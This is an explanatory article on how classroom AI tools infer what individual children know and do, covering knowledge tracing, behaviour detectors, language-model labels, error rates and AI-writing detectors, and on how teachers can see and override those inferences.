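# Teacher Oversight of AI Inferences About Individual Children

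## What does it mean to keep a teacher in the loop?

Much of the software that children use at school sets and marks work and also draws conclusions about each child, such as that a boy has mastered long division, that a girl is guessing, or that a pupil who has stopped typing is bored or upset. Some of these conclusions reach a teacher, but others change what the child sees next without any adult noticing. Teacher oversight is the attempt to make sure that an adult who knows the child can see and change these conclusions. People who design or regulate the tools usually call this keeping a human, or a teacher, "in the loop".

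People use the phrase "teacher in the loop" for quite different arrangements. Here, it means that a teacher can see what a system has concluded about a child and can change either the conclusion or what follows from it. Both are required, so a weekly chart doesn't qualify if the teacher can't change anything, and neither does an "undo" button for decisions the teacher is never shown.

### Records and inferences

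Suppose a 12-year-old is adding fractions on a tablet. She enters 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, makes the same sort of mistake on two more problems, and then types 12/7 where the answer is 7/12. The software marks all four answers wrong and classifies her as lacking the skill. It replaces her next problem with an easier one and puts a red mark beside her name on the teacher's screen.

The four answers are *records*, which are things the system observed. Clicks, pauses and typed messages are also records. "Has not mastered adding fractions" is an *inference*, a claim about the child that the system draws from records. Records are sometimes wrong, usually for ordinary reasons such as her brother using the tablet or the touchscreen missing a digit, but an inference can be wrong even when every record behind it is right.

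A child who adds two fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms, and gets 2/5, seems to misunderstand how fractions work. A child who writes 12/7 when the answer is 7/12 may only have reversed the numbers. Inge Molenaar, a Dutch researcher on learning technology, writes in "Personalisation of learning", a chapter of the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2021*, that a pupil who knows the answer but reverses the numbers needs different feedback from one with a misconception. Software that stores both answers only as "incorrect" loses this difference before it makes any inference about the child. Other possible explanations, such as missing last week's lessons or sleeping badly, don't appear in the records at all.

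### The path of an inference

Ninaus and Sailer (2022), in *Closing the loop*, describe AI-supported learning as a cycle of data recording, pattern detection and adaptation, in which the pupil's response to the adaptation becomes new data. For questions of oversight, it helps to divide the cycle into smaller steps. The system collects records and draws an inference, which someone may or may not see. Someone or something acts on the inference, and the system stores or deletes it. People can control each of these steps, but the person in control is often not the teacher.

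Equipment may collect data automatically, but as Ninaus and Sailer point out, people decide which sensors to use and which data to keep. In the fraction lesson, the system could record only the girl's answers, or also her response times, or even her face through a camera. Developers make most of these choices, and a school makes some when it buys and configures the product. The teacher might have only a smaller choice, such as whether work done at home should count.

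Teachers have the least influence over the step in which the inference is drawn. Developers choose the method and set the cut-off at which "struggling" begins. (The next section explains how the estimate is calculated.) Some methods do not show what an inference is based on. In a 2019 experiment that Ninaus and Sailer recount, a program used people's facial expressions to classify whether they were doing a game version of a maths task. It succeeded, but the method did not show which emotions had mattered. A teacher given such a result could accept or reject it but could not examine the basis for it.

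Someone has to see the inference, and much depends on how the tool presents it. *The TA Framework* (An, Holstein and colleagues, 2020) compares tools that support teachers during a lesson and finds that they differ in how much they interpret before the teacher looks. ClassBeacons, a set of lamps placed around the room, interprets little. Each lamp turns slowly from yellow to green as the teacher spends more time near the group beside it. Teachers liked that the lamps never turn red, because whether an uneven split of their time is good or bad depends on the lesson. Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses, instead delivers a finished judgement by showing a red question mark over the head of a pupil who seems unlikely to master a skill without more help than the software can give.

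A tool can also show both its diagnosis and the pupil's answers. Lumilo displays a pupil's recent errors next to the diagnosis when a teacher asks for detail. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) reports that teachers often used those errors to second-guess the system and look for a deeper cause. With the girl's answers on the screen, a teacher could spot the upside-down fraction in a second or two, but the red mark alone would not have prompted her to look for it.

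Next, either the software or a person acts on the inference. The software might give a hint inside the current problem, choose a different next problem, or change the order of topics for the rest of term. These actions differ greatly in how long they last and how hard they are to undo. A teacher controls this step by approving, altering or reversing the action. An *override* is a change to an inference or to the action the system took because of it.

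Finally, the system keeps or discards the inference. If it keeps it, "has not mastered adding fractions" enters the girl's *learner model*, the system's stored set of inferences about one pupil, and shapes the work she gets tomorrow. An early mistake can then become entrenched, because a pupil who receives only easy fractions never produces the records on hard ones that would show it was wrong. A teacher could prevent this by correcting the entry, giving it an expiry date, or setting the girl a hard problem.

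### The tools

Five kinds of product make inferences about individual pupils. *Tutoring systems* set problems, give hints and adapt to each pupil using a running estimate of what the pupil knows. They were already common before the current wave of AI. According to the 2021 OECD chapter, 45% of Dutch primary schools used Snappet, which adapts arithmetic and language exercises, and the American maths program MATHia had 600,000 users.

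*Pupil chatbots with teacher dashboards* let a child talk to a language model and give the teacher a *dashboard*, a screen that summarises the conversations and shows inferences about a class or a pupil. Not every 12-year-old will use one. New York City announced in September 2026 that it would bar pupil-facing generative AI through eighth grade, although Chalkbeat reported in *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) that which tools the ban covered was still unclear days before term.

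*Early-warning systems* combine attendance, marks and disciplinary records to predict which pupils will drop out. *Safety-monitoring software* scans what pupils write and search for on school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence, and sends an *alert*, an unrequested message to a person about one pupil. Tools that *analyse classroom talk* transcribe a lesson and report, for instance, how much the pupils spoke. They are usually meant to give teachers feedback on their own teaching, but those that can tell voices apart can also report on one child's participation.

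These products differ too much in pace and stakes for a single form of oversight to suit them all. A tutoring system may revise its estimate after every answer, and most single revisions hardly matter. A prediction that a child will leave school comes far less often and can follow the child from one teacher to the next.

### Three positions a teacher can hold

A teacher can approve an action before the system takes it, watch the system work and step in, or review afterwards what it did.

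If the girl's teacher has to *approve* each change, the software proposes the easier problem and waits. The teacher looks at her answers, notices the reversed fraction, and perhaps decides that she needs two minutes of explanation instead of a change of level, so the bad inference doesn't affect her. But in a class of 28 where each pupil gets a new problem every two minutes, a 40-minute lesson would require 560 approvals. A teacher who tried to keep up would have no time for anything else and would soon be tapping "accept" without reading. Prior approval makes sense for rare, important decisions, such as moving the girl to a lower maths group.

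If the teacher *watches and steps in*, the easier problem appears immediately, along with the red mark. The teacher may walk over straight away, or may be busy across the room for ten minutes while the girl works through exercises she doesn't need. The harm is small and easily reversed if the teacher notices, which depends largely on the dashboard or alert and on how many other red marks are showing.

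If the teacher *reviews afterwards*, the girl has already finished the lesson on easier work, and the teacher can restore her level only for the next one. Review's one advantage over watching is that it shows patterns. A teacher going through a week of decisions might find that the software moved nine pupils down on the same day, and that all nine had trouble with the same badly worded question.

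A school can, and probably should, mix the positions within a single product. The software might choose the next problem while a teacher watches, wait for approval before moving a child to another group, and list its decisions on Friday. What a vendor means by "teacher in the loop" depends on which position applies to each decision, so it helps to ask about each decision separately.

### Where the idea came from

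Much of the current vocabulary for keeping a teacher in the loop comes from two texts. One is Molenaar's 2021 chapter, which took the six levels that engineers use to describe self-driving cars and applied them to classrooms.

| Level | Who organises the learning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Teacher control | The teacher alone | A lesson in which software organises nothing |
| 1. Teacher assistance | The teacher, with added information | Dashboards |
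| 2. Partial automation | Software does particular tasks and the teacher monitors all of them | Snappet |
| 3. Conditional automation | Software does more, and notifies the teacher at critical moments | MATHia |
| 4. High automation | Software, within one subject; the teacher need not monitor | MathSpring, a maths tutor |
| 5. Full automation | Software, across subjects | None in schools |

Molenaar did not present the top of the scale as a goal, and wrote that full automation may never suit education. Molenaar also reported that teachers often felt tutoring systems pushed them out of the loop, and suggested that this was one reason schools had been slow to adopt them. However, the scale measures control over the lesson, not over inferences. At level 1 the teacher decides everything that happens in the room, but the dashboard may still display a false claim about a child that the teacher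 cannot correct.

The other text is the U.S. Department of Education's 2023 report *AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning*, whose first recommendation was to keep humans in the loop wherever AI detects patterns or automates decisions in education. It called for inspectable, explainable systems that people can override. It compared the future it recommended to an electric bike, on which the rider steers and the motor reduces the effort, rather than a robot vacuum cleaner, which works unattended.

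The report was non-binding advice. K-12 Dive, an American education news site, reported that the Trump administration abolished the office that produced it, the Office of Educational Technology, in March 2025 and that the office's publications then disappeared from the web, though a European association keeps an archive. That July the U.S. Department of Education issued new guidance, which lets schools spend federal grants on AI tutoring and stresses the role of parents and teachers in guiding its use. In December 2026 the Department withdrew 118 older guidance documents, according to *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026). One of them dealt with AI bias, according to *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026).

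### Why have a teacher there at all?

One of the two usual reasons for keeping a teacher in the loop is that teachers have information the system lacks. Holstein and Aleven describe a lesson in which the Lumilo glasses alerted a teacher that a seventh-grader might be off task. The teacher thought this was out of character and asked how the pupil was feeling. It turned out that the pupil's girlfriend or boyfriend had ended their relationship the weekend before, and the teacher offered a day off from maths. The alert was useful and apparently correct, but the tutoring software's records could not have revealed the cause, and the usual remedy for idling would have been the wrong one. This is a single story that the glasses' own designers picked out as memorable, so it doesn't show how often teachers add such information.

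The other reason is that someone must answer for decisions about a child. If the girl's parents ask why she is doing easier work than her friends, they are owed an explanation from someone with the authority to change it. This argument would hold even if teachers were slightly less accurate than software, and it is stronger when the stakes are higher. Ninaus and Sailer give the example of a system that wrongly classes a pupil as unready for higher secondary education, and they argue for deciding case by case how much decision-making power to hand over.

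Both reasons assume that the teacher actually exercises judgement, but many things can prevent this. The screen may hide the records, or an override may change the display but not the next task. Teachers also have little time. In the Lumilo classrooms, they spent about 24 seconds on each visit to a pupil. They may also be prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Under those conditions, a teacher takes the blame for decisions that the software in effect made. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, called the human in the loop the most problematic of the Department's recommendations and warned against treating it as a silver bullet.

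Research outside schools gives the worry some support. Holstein and Aleven cite an experiment on predicting criminal risk in which adding people produced worse predictions than the model made alone. In another study they cite, showing people more of a model's workings left them less able to catch its errors, apparently because of information overload. They also note that many such disappointing results come from online crowdworkers doing tasks that need expert knowledge. A maths teacher looking at a familiar pupil's fractions is much better placed to catch an error, but may still miss one during a busy lesson.

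## How do classroom tools infer what a child knows and does?

In many tutoring systems, the red mark beside the girl's name in the fractions lesson would come from a single number, the estimated probability that she has mastered adding fractions. The software updates this number after each answer and compares it with a cut-off. Researchers call this *knowledge tracing*. *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) introduced the original method, now usually called Bayesian knowledge tracing because it uses Bayes' rule. Products that children use today still depend on this method, and a reader can follow every step with a calculator.

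### Updating the estimate after each answer

The method treats a skill as something a child either has or lacks. Nobody can observe which is true, so the software stores a probability, P(L), that the child has the skill. Four parameters determine how P(L) changes. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | P(L) before the first answer | 0.30 |
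| Learning rate, t | Chance that a pupil who lacks the skill acquires it by the next problem | 0.10 |
| Guess, g | Chance that a pupil who lacks the skill answers correctly anyway | 0.20 |
| Slip, s | Chance that a pupil who has the skill answers wrongly | 0.10 |

Suppose one of the girl's classmates gets his first problem right. He may have the skill and not have slipped, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. Or he may lack the skill and have guessed, which has a probability of 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The new estimate is the first figure as a share of the two together:

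P(L) after a right answer = P(L)(1−s) / [P(L)(1−s) + (1−P(L))g] = 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66

The software then allows for the chance that he learned something from the problem:

P(L) for the next problem = P(L) + (1−P(L))t = 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.10 = 0.69

If his second answer is wrong, the calculation has the same shape but compares a slip with an unsuccessful guess:

P(L) after a wrong answer = P(L)s / [P(L)s + (1−P(L))(1−g)] = 0.07 / 0.32 = 0.22

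The learning step raises this to 0.30, so after one right answer and one wrong one, the estimate is back where it started. If he had answered three problems correctly in a row, the estimate would have risen to 0.69, then 0.92, then 0.98, which is above the usual mastery threshold of 0.95.

The order of the answers matters a great deal. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, point out that a pupil who alternates between right and wrong gets the same percentage as one who gets three wrong and then three right, though the second pupil looks much more like someone who has learned the skill. Knowledge tracing separates them sharply:

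| Answers, in order | Percentage right | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong | 50% | 0.30 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right, right | 50% | 0.95 |
| Right, right, right, wrong | 75% | 0.89 |

With the same parameters, the girl's four wrong answers lower her estimate to 0.11. If the software had counted her reversed fraction as right, her estimate would be 0.43.

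### Where the parameters come from

Developers usually obtain the four values with a program that finds the ones that best fit past pupils' answers. *pyBKT* (Badrinath, Wang and Pardos, 2021) reports values fitted to American data from 2009–10. For a skill called "Polynomial Factors", they included a starting knowledge of 0.17, a learning rate of 0.13 and a guess rate of 0.26. A developer can judge whether such numbers are plausible. For example, a guess rate of 0.26 would be reasonable for a multiple-choice question with four options but suspicious for one where the pupil must type an expression.

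The standard version sets these values for each skill and uses the same ones for every pupil. A child who often hits the wrong key is given the same slip rate as a careful typist, so the software counts more of her typing errors as gaps in knowledge. The standard version also assumes that pupils never forget. If a boy passes the mark in October and answers no more questions on the skill, his estimate is unchanged in June. Researchers have built versions that let the values differ between pupils or add a chance of forgetting. A school would have to find out which version its product uses.

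The fitted values are also less certain than they look. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, note that several sets of values can explain the same answers equally well, and that most fitting programs return a single best value with no margin of error. Their software calculates the margin, but it is a tool for researchers, and a teacher looking at a progress bar still cannot tell whether the slip rate behind it was well established.

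Many newer knowledge-tracing models are neural networks, which learn from long histories of answers across many skills. They generally predict a pupil's next answer better than the older method does. But they have no guess or slip rate to inspect, and Pradhan and colleagues observe that they offer little insight into how the pupil is learning. Part of their advantage may come from being compared with a weak version of the older method, which predicted nearly as well on several datasets once researchers let it include forgetting.

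### What "mastered" leaves out

The last step turns the probability into a label: the pupil has "mastered" the skill only if the probability is 0.95 or higher. This threshold comes from Corbett and Anderson's method and doesn't carry over to other models. In *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) applied a cut-off of 0.80 to American middle-school maths data. Pupils reached it in 89% of cases under Bayesian knowledge tracing and 11% under a neural network, where a case is one pupil's answers on one skill.

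The main reason is that Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates the chance that a pupil has the skill, whereas the neural network estimates the chance that her next answer will be right. In the example above, even a pupil who certainly has the skill slips one time in ten, so her chance of a right answer never exceeds 0.90. With a cut-off of 0.95 on that number, she would never move on. A supplier that changes the model but keeps the same cut-off can therefore change which children move on, even though the wording on the teacher's screen stays the same.

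A teacher who sees only the label can't tell a pupil at 0.94 from one at 0.11, although the first probably needs one more problem and the second needs teaching. The label also leaves out the pupil's answers, including the upside-down fraction, and how many answers it is based on. In the middle-school data, the pupils who reached 0.80 under the Bayesian method did so after an average of 1.4 answers.

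Zhang and colleagues give some idea of how much information the mastery cutoff discards. They used records from Rori, a maths tutor that pupils in seven African countries use through WhatsApp. Rori lets pupils move on without reaching a mastery cutoff, so the researchers could compare how pupils above and below the usual cutoff of 0.95 did in the next lesson. Pupils who had finished just below it, between 0.90 and 0.95, did about as well as those just above it, between 0.95 and 0.98, with 66% and 69% of answers right. Pupils at 0.98 or higher did much better, with 83%. These are raw averages, and the gaps shrank once the researchers allowed for differences between pupils and problems.

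Showing teachers the probability that a pupil has mastered a skill would help somewhat. In *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019), teachers said they couldn't judge whether a 70% probability of mastery was good or bad for a given skill and amount of practice. They were much more interested in seeing the steps a pupil had taken from one line of algebra to the next.

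### How detectors label behaviour

Knowledge tracing uses right and wrong answers and ignores almost everything else a child does. Other programs, called *detectors*, label behaviour. The Lumilo glasses used several, which Karumbaiah, Borchers and colleagues, in *Teacher Noticing and Student Learning in Human-AI Partnered Classrooms*, list along with indicators of high and low error rates. Five of them recur across many tools:

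| Behaviour | Records behind the label | Another way a pupil could produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Idling | Time since the last action | Working the problem out on paper |
| Rapid attempts | Seconds between answers | Correcting a typing mistake |
| Hint abuse | Hint requests and the time spent on each | Going back to a hint she has already read |
| Hint avoidance | Repeated errors with no hint request | Asking the child at the next desk |
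| Unproductive persistence | Many attempts at a skill without mastery | Having missed the lesson it depends on |

The simplest detectors are rules written by people. Jin, Borchers and colleagues, in *Who to Help?*, applied a set of them to MATHia records from 358 pupils in 15 American classes. The rules classed pupils as idle after two minutes without any action, as struggling after three or more unsuccessful attempts at mastering a skill, and as doing well if their error rate over the last ten actions was below 20%. Such rules are easy to understand, and they plainly involve choices. MATHia's own teacher app waits five minutes before it shows a pupil as idle, so a girl who spends three minutes drawing fraction bars in her exercise book would be classed as idle under the study's rule but not under the app's.

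Rules are harder to write for "gaming the system", researchers' term for getting through the software without learning, mostly by guessing systematically or clicking through hints until the answer appears. So people often label examples first. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Researchers cut the activity logs into clips of eight actions, and two of them separately judged whether each of the same 100 clips showed gaming. Their agreement was 0.86 on the kappa scale, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They then labelled the remaining clips, for a total of 39 out of 117 marked as gaming.

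To train a detector on such labels, a developer turns each clip into measurements, such as the average pause before an answer or the number of hints in a row. A learning program then finds combinations of measurements that reproduce the human labels and applies them to pupils nobody has labelled. The labellers saw only a log, so the detector can pick up only what the log showed them. Two labellers may agree closely and still both misread the child, because they never met the child.

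Training a model isn't always better than writing the rules by hand. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) describes a comparison on algebra data in which patterns taken from a human expert's reasoning reached a kappa of 0.33 on new examples, against 0.22 for a trained model, though neither score is high. Detectors can also become less accurate as software and pupils change. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, a decision tree, an older method that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the measurements, still worked on data from 16 years later, while newer methods did worse.

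### The same clicks, different causes

Holstein and colleagues report that a pupil in the Lumilo classrooms set off an alert that read "Abusing hints?". The teacher found this out of character and went over to ask. The pupil turned out to be colour-blind and had been relying on hints because the tutoring software marked right answers in green and wrong ones in red. The pupil had made the hint requests, and the detector had applied its rule correctly. The mistake was in the word "abusing", which is a claim about motive that clicks alone could not establish.

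Pupils' beliefs about help can also affect what they click. Roll, Aleven and McLaren's *The Help Tutor* describes pupils who seem to think that only weak people ask for help, or that making an error is better than asking for a hint. A child with those beliefs will avoid hints and guess. Her log may look much like that of a child who doesn't care, but she needs a different conversation with her teacher.

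Some behaviour detectors also use the knowledge estimate, so an error in that estimate can lead the software to misjudge the pupil's behaviour too. EdSurge's *When Asking for Help Hurts Learning* (2015) describes a model that classified each action in a geometry tutor using the pupil's skill level, the time spent on the problem and recent behaviour. Whether a hint request counts as sensible depends partly on whether the pupil could have managed without it. If the software overestimates what the pupil knows, it is more likely to classify an honest request for help as misuse of hints.

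Teachers can help catch such problems before a tool reaches a classroom. Holstein and colleagues replayed recorded lessons at full speed in empty computer labs while teachers walked around in the glasses, as if the pupils were there. The teachers noticed alerts that came too easily or too late, and the researchers changed the rules between sessions and sometimes during them. The definition of "struggling" began as a high recent error rate and grew to include avoiding hints and being stuck despite using hints well. Teachers insisted on understanding exactly what set off a misuse alert, since they might have to justify it to the pupil. They were more willing to accept an opaque method for detecting unproductive persistence if it sent them to a child sooner, because they could then look for themselves. It seems right to require better grounds for an alert that accuses a pupil than for one that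 suggests the teacher go and look.

### What one widely used product computes

*Orchestrating Classrooms and Tutoring with Carnegie Learning's MATHia and LiveLab* (Fancsali, Sandbothe and Ritter, 2023) describes the calculations behind MATHia, a tutoring program, and LiveLab, the app in which teachers follow a lesson. All three authors work for Carnegie Learning, which makes both. MATHia uses Bayesian knowledge tracing to estimate the probability that a pupil has mastered each skill in a topic, and a tick appears beside a skill when its estimate reaches 0.95. A pupil who hasn't mastered every skill after a certain number of problems, typically 25, moves to the next topic anyway. A pupil can therefore finish a topic without mastering it, and LiveLab notifies the teacher when this happens.

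LiveLab also gives each pupil a status: "idle" after five minutes without activity, "monitor" if three or fewer of their last ten actions were correct, and "working" otherwise.

In LiveLab, a life-preserver icon marks pupils who seem likely to run out of problems before they master the topic. LiveLab puts the current knowledge-tracing estimate for a skill into a formula fitted to earlier pupils' results at the same point in their practice. In effect, each skill has a minimum estimate for each successive problem, and falling below any of these minimums triggers the icon. Carnegie Learning's *At-Risk Student Alert In LiveLab* gives teachers the example of a pupil who hasn't mastered a skill by the fifth problem, when most others have. The icon is a forecast made from the same answers as the tick marks, so a low skill bar and a life preserver are not two independent signs of trouble.

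The descriptions written for teachers are less precise than the calculations. Carnegie Learning's help page *Using LiveLab to Support Students* describes pupils with the "monitor" status as those who need support "relative to the rest of the class". But under the rule in the technical paper, a pupil's status doesn't depend on how the rest of the class is doing. If the product still works that way, half the class could be on "monitor" during a hard topic, and a teacher who had read only the help page would misunderstand what that meant.

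### How a language model turns a chat into a label

A tool that chats with children can assess them without using a language model. The estimates that Zhang and colleagues studied in Rori came from knowledge tracing, based only on whether the pupil's first attempt at each problem was right.

Other tools give the conversation itself to a language model. The software combines the messages into one text and adds the developer's prewritten instructions. For a summary, the developer might request three sentences that a teacher can read at a glance. For a misconception label, the developer might list common errors, such as adding the tops and bottoms of fractions, and tell the model to pick one or none. An engagement rating needs a scale, perhaps from 1 for one-word replies to 5 for a pupil who explains her thinking and asks questions. The model then generates a response piece by piece, choosing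 each piece according to probabilities it calculates from all the text so far. The software extracts the label or rating from the response and puts it on the dashboard.

Suppose the girl types that you add the top numbers and then add the bottom numbers, and later answers "ok" and "idk" several times. The model would probably choose the right misconception, because she has stated it in her own words. It might also rate her engagement at 2 out of 5, because short replies fit the description of a low score. But she may be a slow typist, be writing in her second language, or have started working on paper. A summary saying that she "misunderstood fraction addition and lost interest" would combine a well-supported claim with a weak one, and a teacher couldn't tell which was which without opening the chat.

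Language models can use much of the information that knowledge tracing discards. Given the answer 12/7 and a sentence about how she got it, a model might well detect that the pupil used a correct method but got the fraction upside down. However, nobody can retrace the model's calculation. With knowledge tracing, anyone who has the four parameters and a pupil's answers can work out 0.69 by hand, then change the slip rate and see how the result changes. A large language model has billions of parameters, and none of them represents guessing or slipping. A developer can inspect the instructions and a teacher can read the chat, but neither can follow the steps between the chat and the rating.

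Asking the model for its reasons only partly solves this, because the explanation is also generated text and may be plausible without describing what produced the rating. Quotations from the chat are more useful, provided the software checks that the pupil typed them. A small change to the instructions or a new version of the model can also change the rating for the same conversation. A fall from 4 to 2 between March and April might therefore come from a supplier's update rather than a change in the child.

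### Microphones and cameras

Group talk needs extra steps before a language model can use it. Microphones record the group, speech-recognition software turns the sound into text, and, if the tool reports on individual children, another program works out who was speaking. Each step can introduce errors that carry into later steps. If the software misses a quiet boy's one good idea, no later step can restore it, and the dashboard may show that he didn't take part.

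A research project in Arcadia, a rural school district in Wisconsin, has used AI to follow sixth-graders' group discussions. In *The future of AI in the classroom*, Finkelmeyer describes a science lesson in which groups of three or four designed a tsunami detection system with a recording device beside each table. The AI system transcribes and summarises the conversations, and an iPad shows the teacher which groups are discussing the key ideas, who might be struggling and whether everyone is participating. Commercial systems often have trouble with these pupils' informal mix of English and Spanish, so the researchers are adapting openly available language models. They run these models on school or university servers to keep the recordings private, and accept that the models are less powerful.

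Cameras can also record where a pupil's head is pointing, where the eyes are looking and how the face moves. Niculescu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On the development of an AI performance and behavioural measures for teaching*, tested such equipment in Singapore, though with university classes rather than schoolchildren. Phones on the tables logged some students' gaze, head position and facial features. The researchers suggest that gaze could show whether a student is attending to the front of the room, and that frequent blinking or yawning could be a sign of disengagement. However, they never labelled the video of the students, and the measures they finished describe the teacher's movements, gestures and voice. The link between gaze and attention therefore remained a suggestion. It would be hard to justify, since a student looking down at her notes may be listening closely.

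## How often are the inferences wrong, and for whom?

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is an alert about a pupil who doesn't have the problem, and a *missed case* is a pupil who has the problem but gets no alert. To judge how far to trust an alert, teachers also need to know what share of alerts are right, which they can't learn from an overall accuracy figure.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 pupils are stuck and need help. A detector finds 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980.

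| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not stuck | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts are right, or about 27%. Yet the detector is correct about 949 of the 1,000 pupils, so it could truthfully be advertised as 95% accurate. Software that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate but would find none of the pupils who are stuck. False alarms outnumber true ones because pupils who are fine outnumber pupils who are stuck by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

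An alert that is right 27% of the time can still be useful, because the pupils it flags are about 13 times as likely as average to need help, and an unneeded visit takes the teacher perhaps half a minute. A 27% chance of being right would be a poor basis for accusing a child of something. The odds would probably be worse still for software that scans for signs of self-harm, because true cases are rarer.

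### What a child knows

Researchers can't check a claim of mastery directly, so they usually measure how well a model predicts a pupil's next answer. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,600 students on an online learning platform, with 40 predictions for each. Most of its authors work for Eedi, a maths-learning company. Three neural knowledge-tracing models were right 72% to 73% of the time. A baseline that used only how often students in general got each question right scored 66.5%. Using the individual student's history therefore added about six correct predictions in every hundred, and the models still got more than a quarter wrong.

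This test is harsh in that even a perfect estimate of mastery couldn't predict every slip or lucky guess. It is also lenient, because two-thirds of the answers were right. A model that predicted success every time would score 66.5% but miss every pupil who was about to answer wrongly.

Researchers often report AUC instead, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Meng and colleagues got 0.57 for Bayesian knowledge tracing on American middle-school maths and 0.51 on Taiwanese school maths, compared with 0.75 and 0.70 for a neural network. But Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, got about 0.84 for the Bayesian method and 0.74 for the same kind of neural network. They used newer records and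 a version of the Bayesian method that allows for forgetting. Because these results differ so much, one can infer little about a particular product's accuracy from the name of its method.

### How a child behaves

Detectors of "gaming the system" show the base-rate problem with real pupils. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* describes a detector built from a year of records from 59 algebra pupils. It was 91% accurate on clips that weren't used to train it. But only about 6% of the clips showed gaming, so a program that never flagged anyone would have been about 94% accurate. The detector caught 42% of the gaming, and 32% of its flags were right. That is roughly 25 true flags, 53 false flags and 35 missed cases per 1,000 clips. The patterns taken from a human expert caught more of the gaming, 53%, but a slightly smaller share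 of their flags were right.

"Right" here means that the detector agreed with a person who labelled the log, and people don't always agree with each other. For *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, two researchers separately labelled 60 clips from MATHia and reached a kappa of 0.62. That is just above the 0.6 that researchers in the field often accept, and well below the 0.86 in the study described earlier.

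A rule can also fail without any visible error. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) describes a rule for "wheel-spinning", or unproductive persistence, that required, among other conditions, more than ten attempts at a skill without three right answers in a row. The rule found no cases in samples from two large collections of student records. It therefore raised no false alarms, but it seems unlikely that nobody in either sample was stuck. More likely, the rule required more attempts than most pupils make in one session.

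### What a language model concludes about a child

General-purpose language models have done poorly at predicting pupils' answers. In the Eedi test, GPT-4o mini was right 59% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only matched the 66.5% baseline. The best of four models in *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) was right 56% of the time, when predicting "correct" for every question would have scored 51%. Training on pupils' answers helps, but *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) reports that a small model trained this way, Llama 3 8B, was still less accurate than a knowledge-tracing network, and its estimates were less stable from one answer to the next. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

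In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 overestimated the chance that a learner would get the next step right by 0.33 on average, and the error rose to 0.47 when it was given more context. A dashboard with this bias would raise few false alarms but miss many pupils who were struggling. Teachers would find these mistakes harder to notice because the results would look reassuring.

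An AI's rating of a pupil's engagement is harder to check than its claim about what the pupil knows, which can at least be compared with what the pupil does next. Developers can compare an engagement rating only with other people's readings of the same chat or with the child's own account, and either may be wrong.

### Whether a child used AI to cheat

AI-writing detectors infer misconduct from a pupil's text. Many respond to how predictable the words are. Language models tend to write predictable text, but so do people with a limited vocabulary.

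In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) restates their results. The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. False alarms rose when the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the eighth-graders' vocabulary and fell when they had it enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

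Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, replied that its tool showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. That minimum is a limitation in schools, where a lot of children's writing is shorter. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts Turnitin's reply and also notes anecdotal evidence of false alarms about autistic writers.

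The best current detectors raise few false alarms under careful settings. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on admissions essays from before the release of ChatGPT, when nearly all writing was human. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI". But also counting GPTZero's "mixed" label and less confident results raised its false alarms about tenfold, and counting Pangram's "mixed" label raised its false alarms sharply. A school that treats "mixed" as evidence of cheating is therefore using a much less reliable test than one that counts only "AI" labels.

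Other detectors are far worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. The share of human-written texts flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Professional editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', even though the author and content stayed the same. The writers were adult researchers, so the figures don't carry over directly to a 12-year-old's book report, but they show that one detector's results are a poor guide to another's. A 0% rate doesn't prove that a detector is good, because a detector that never flags anything would also have that rate.

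Detectors also miss a lot of AI-generated text. Fortune (2026) cites a study of 14 tools in which about 20% of AI-generated texts passed as human. The figure rose to 52% after someone edited the text by hand and to 71% after software paraphrased it. Pupils who know how to disguise AI writing can therefore often avoid detection.

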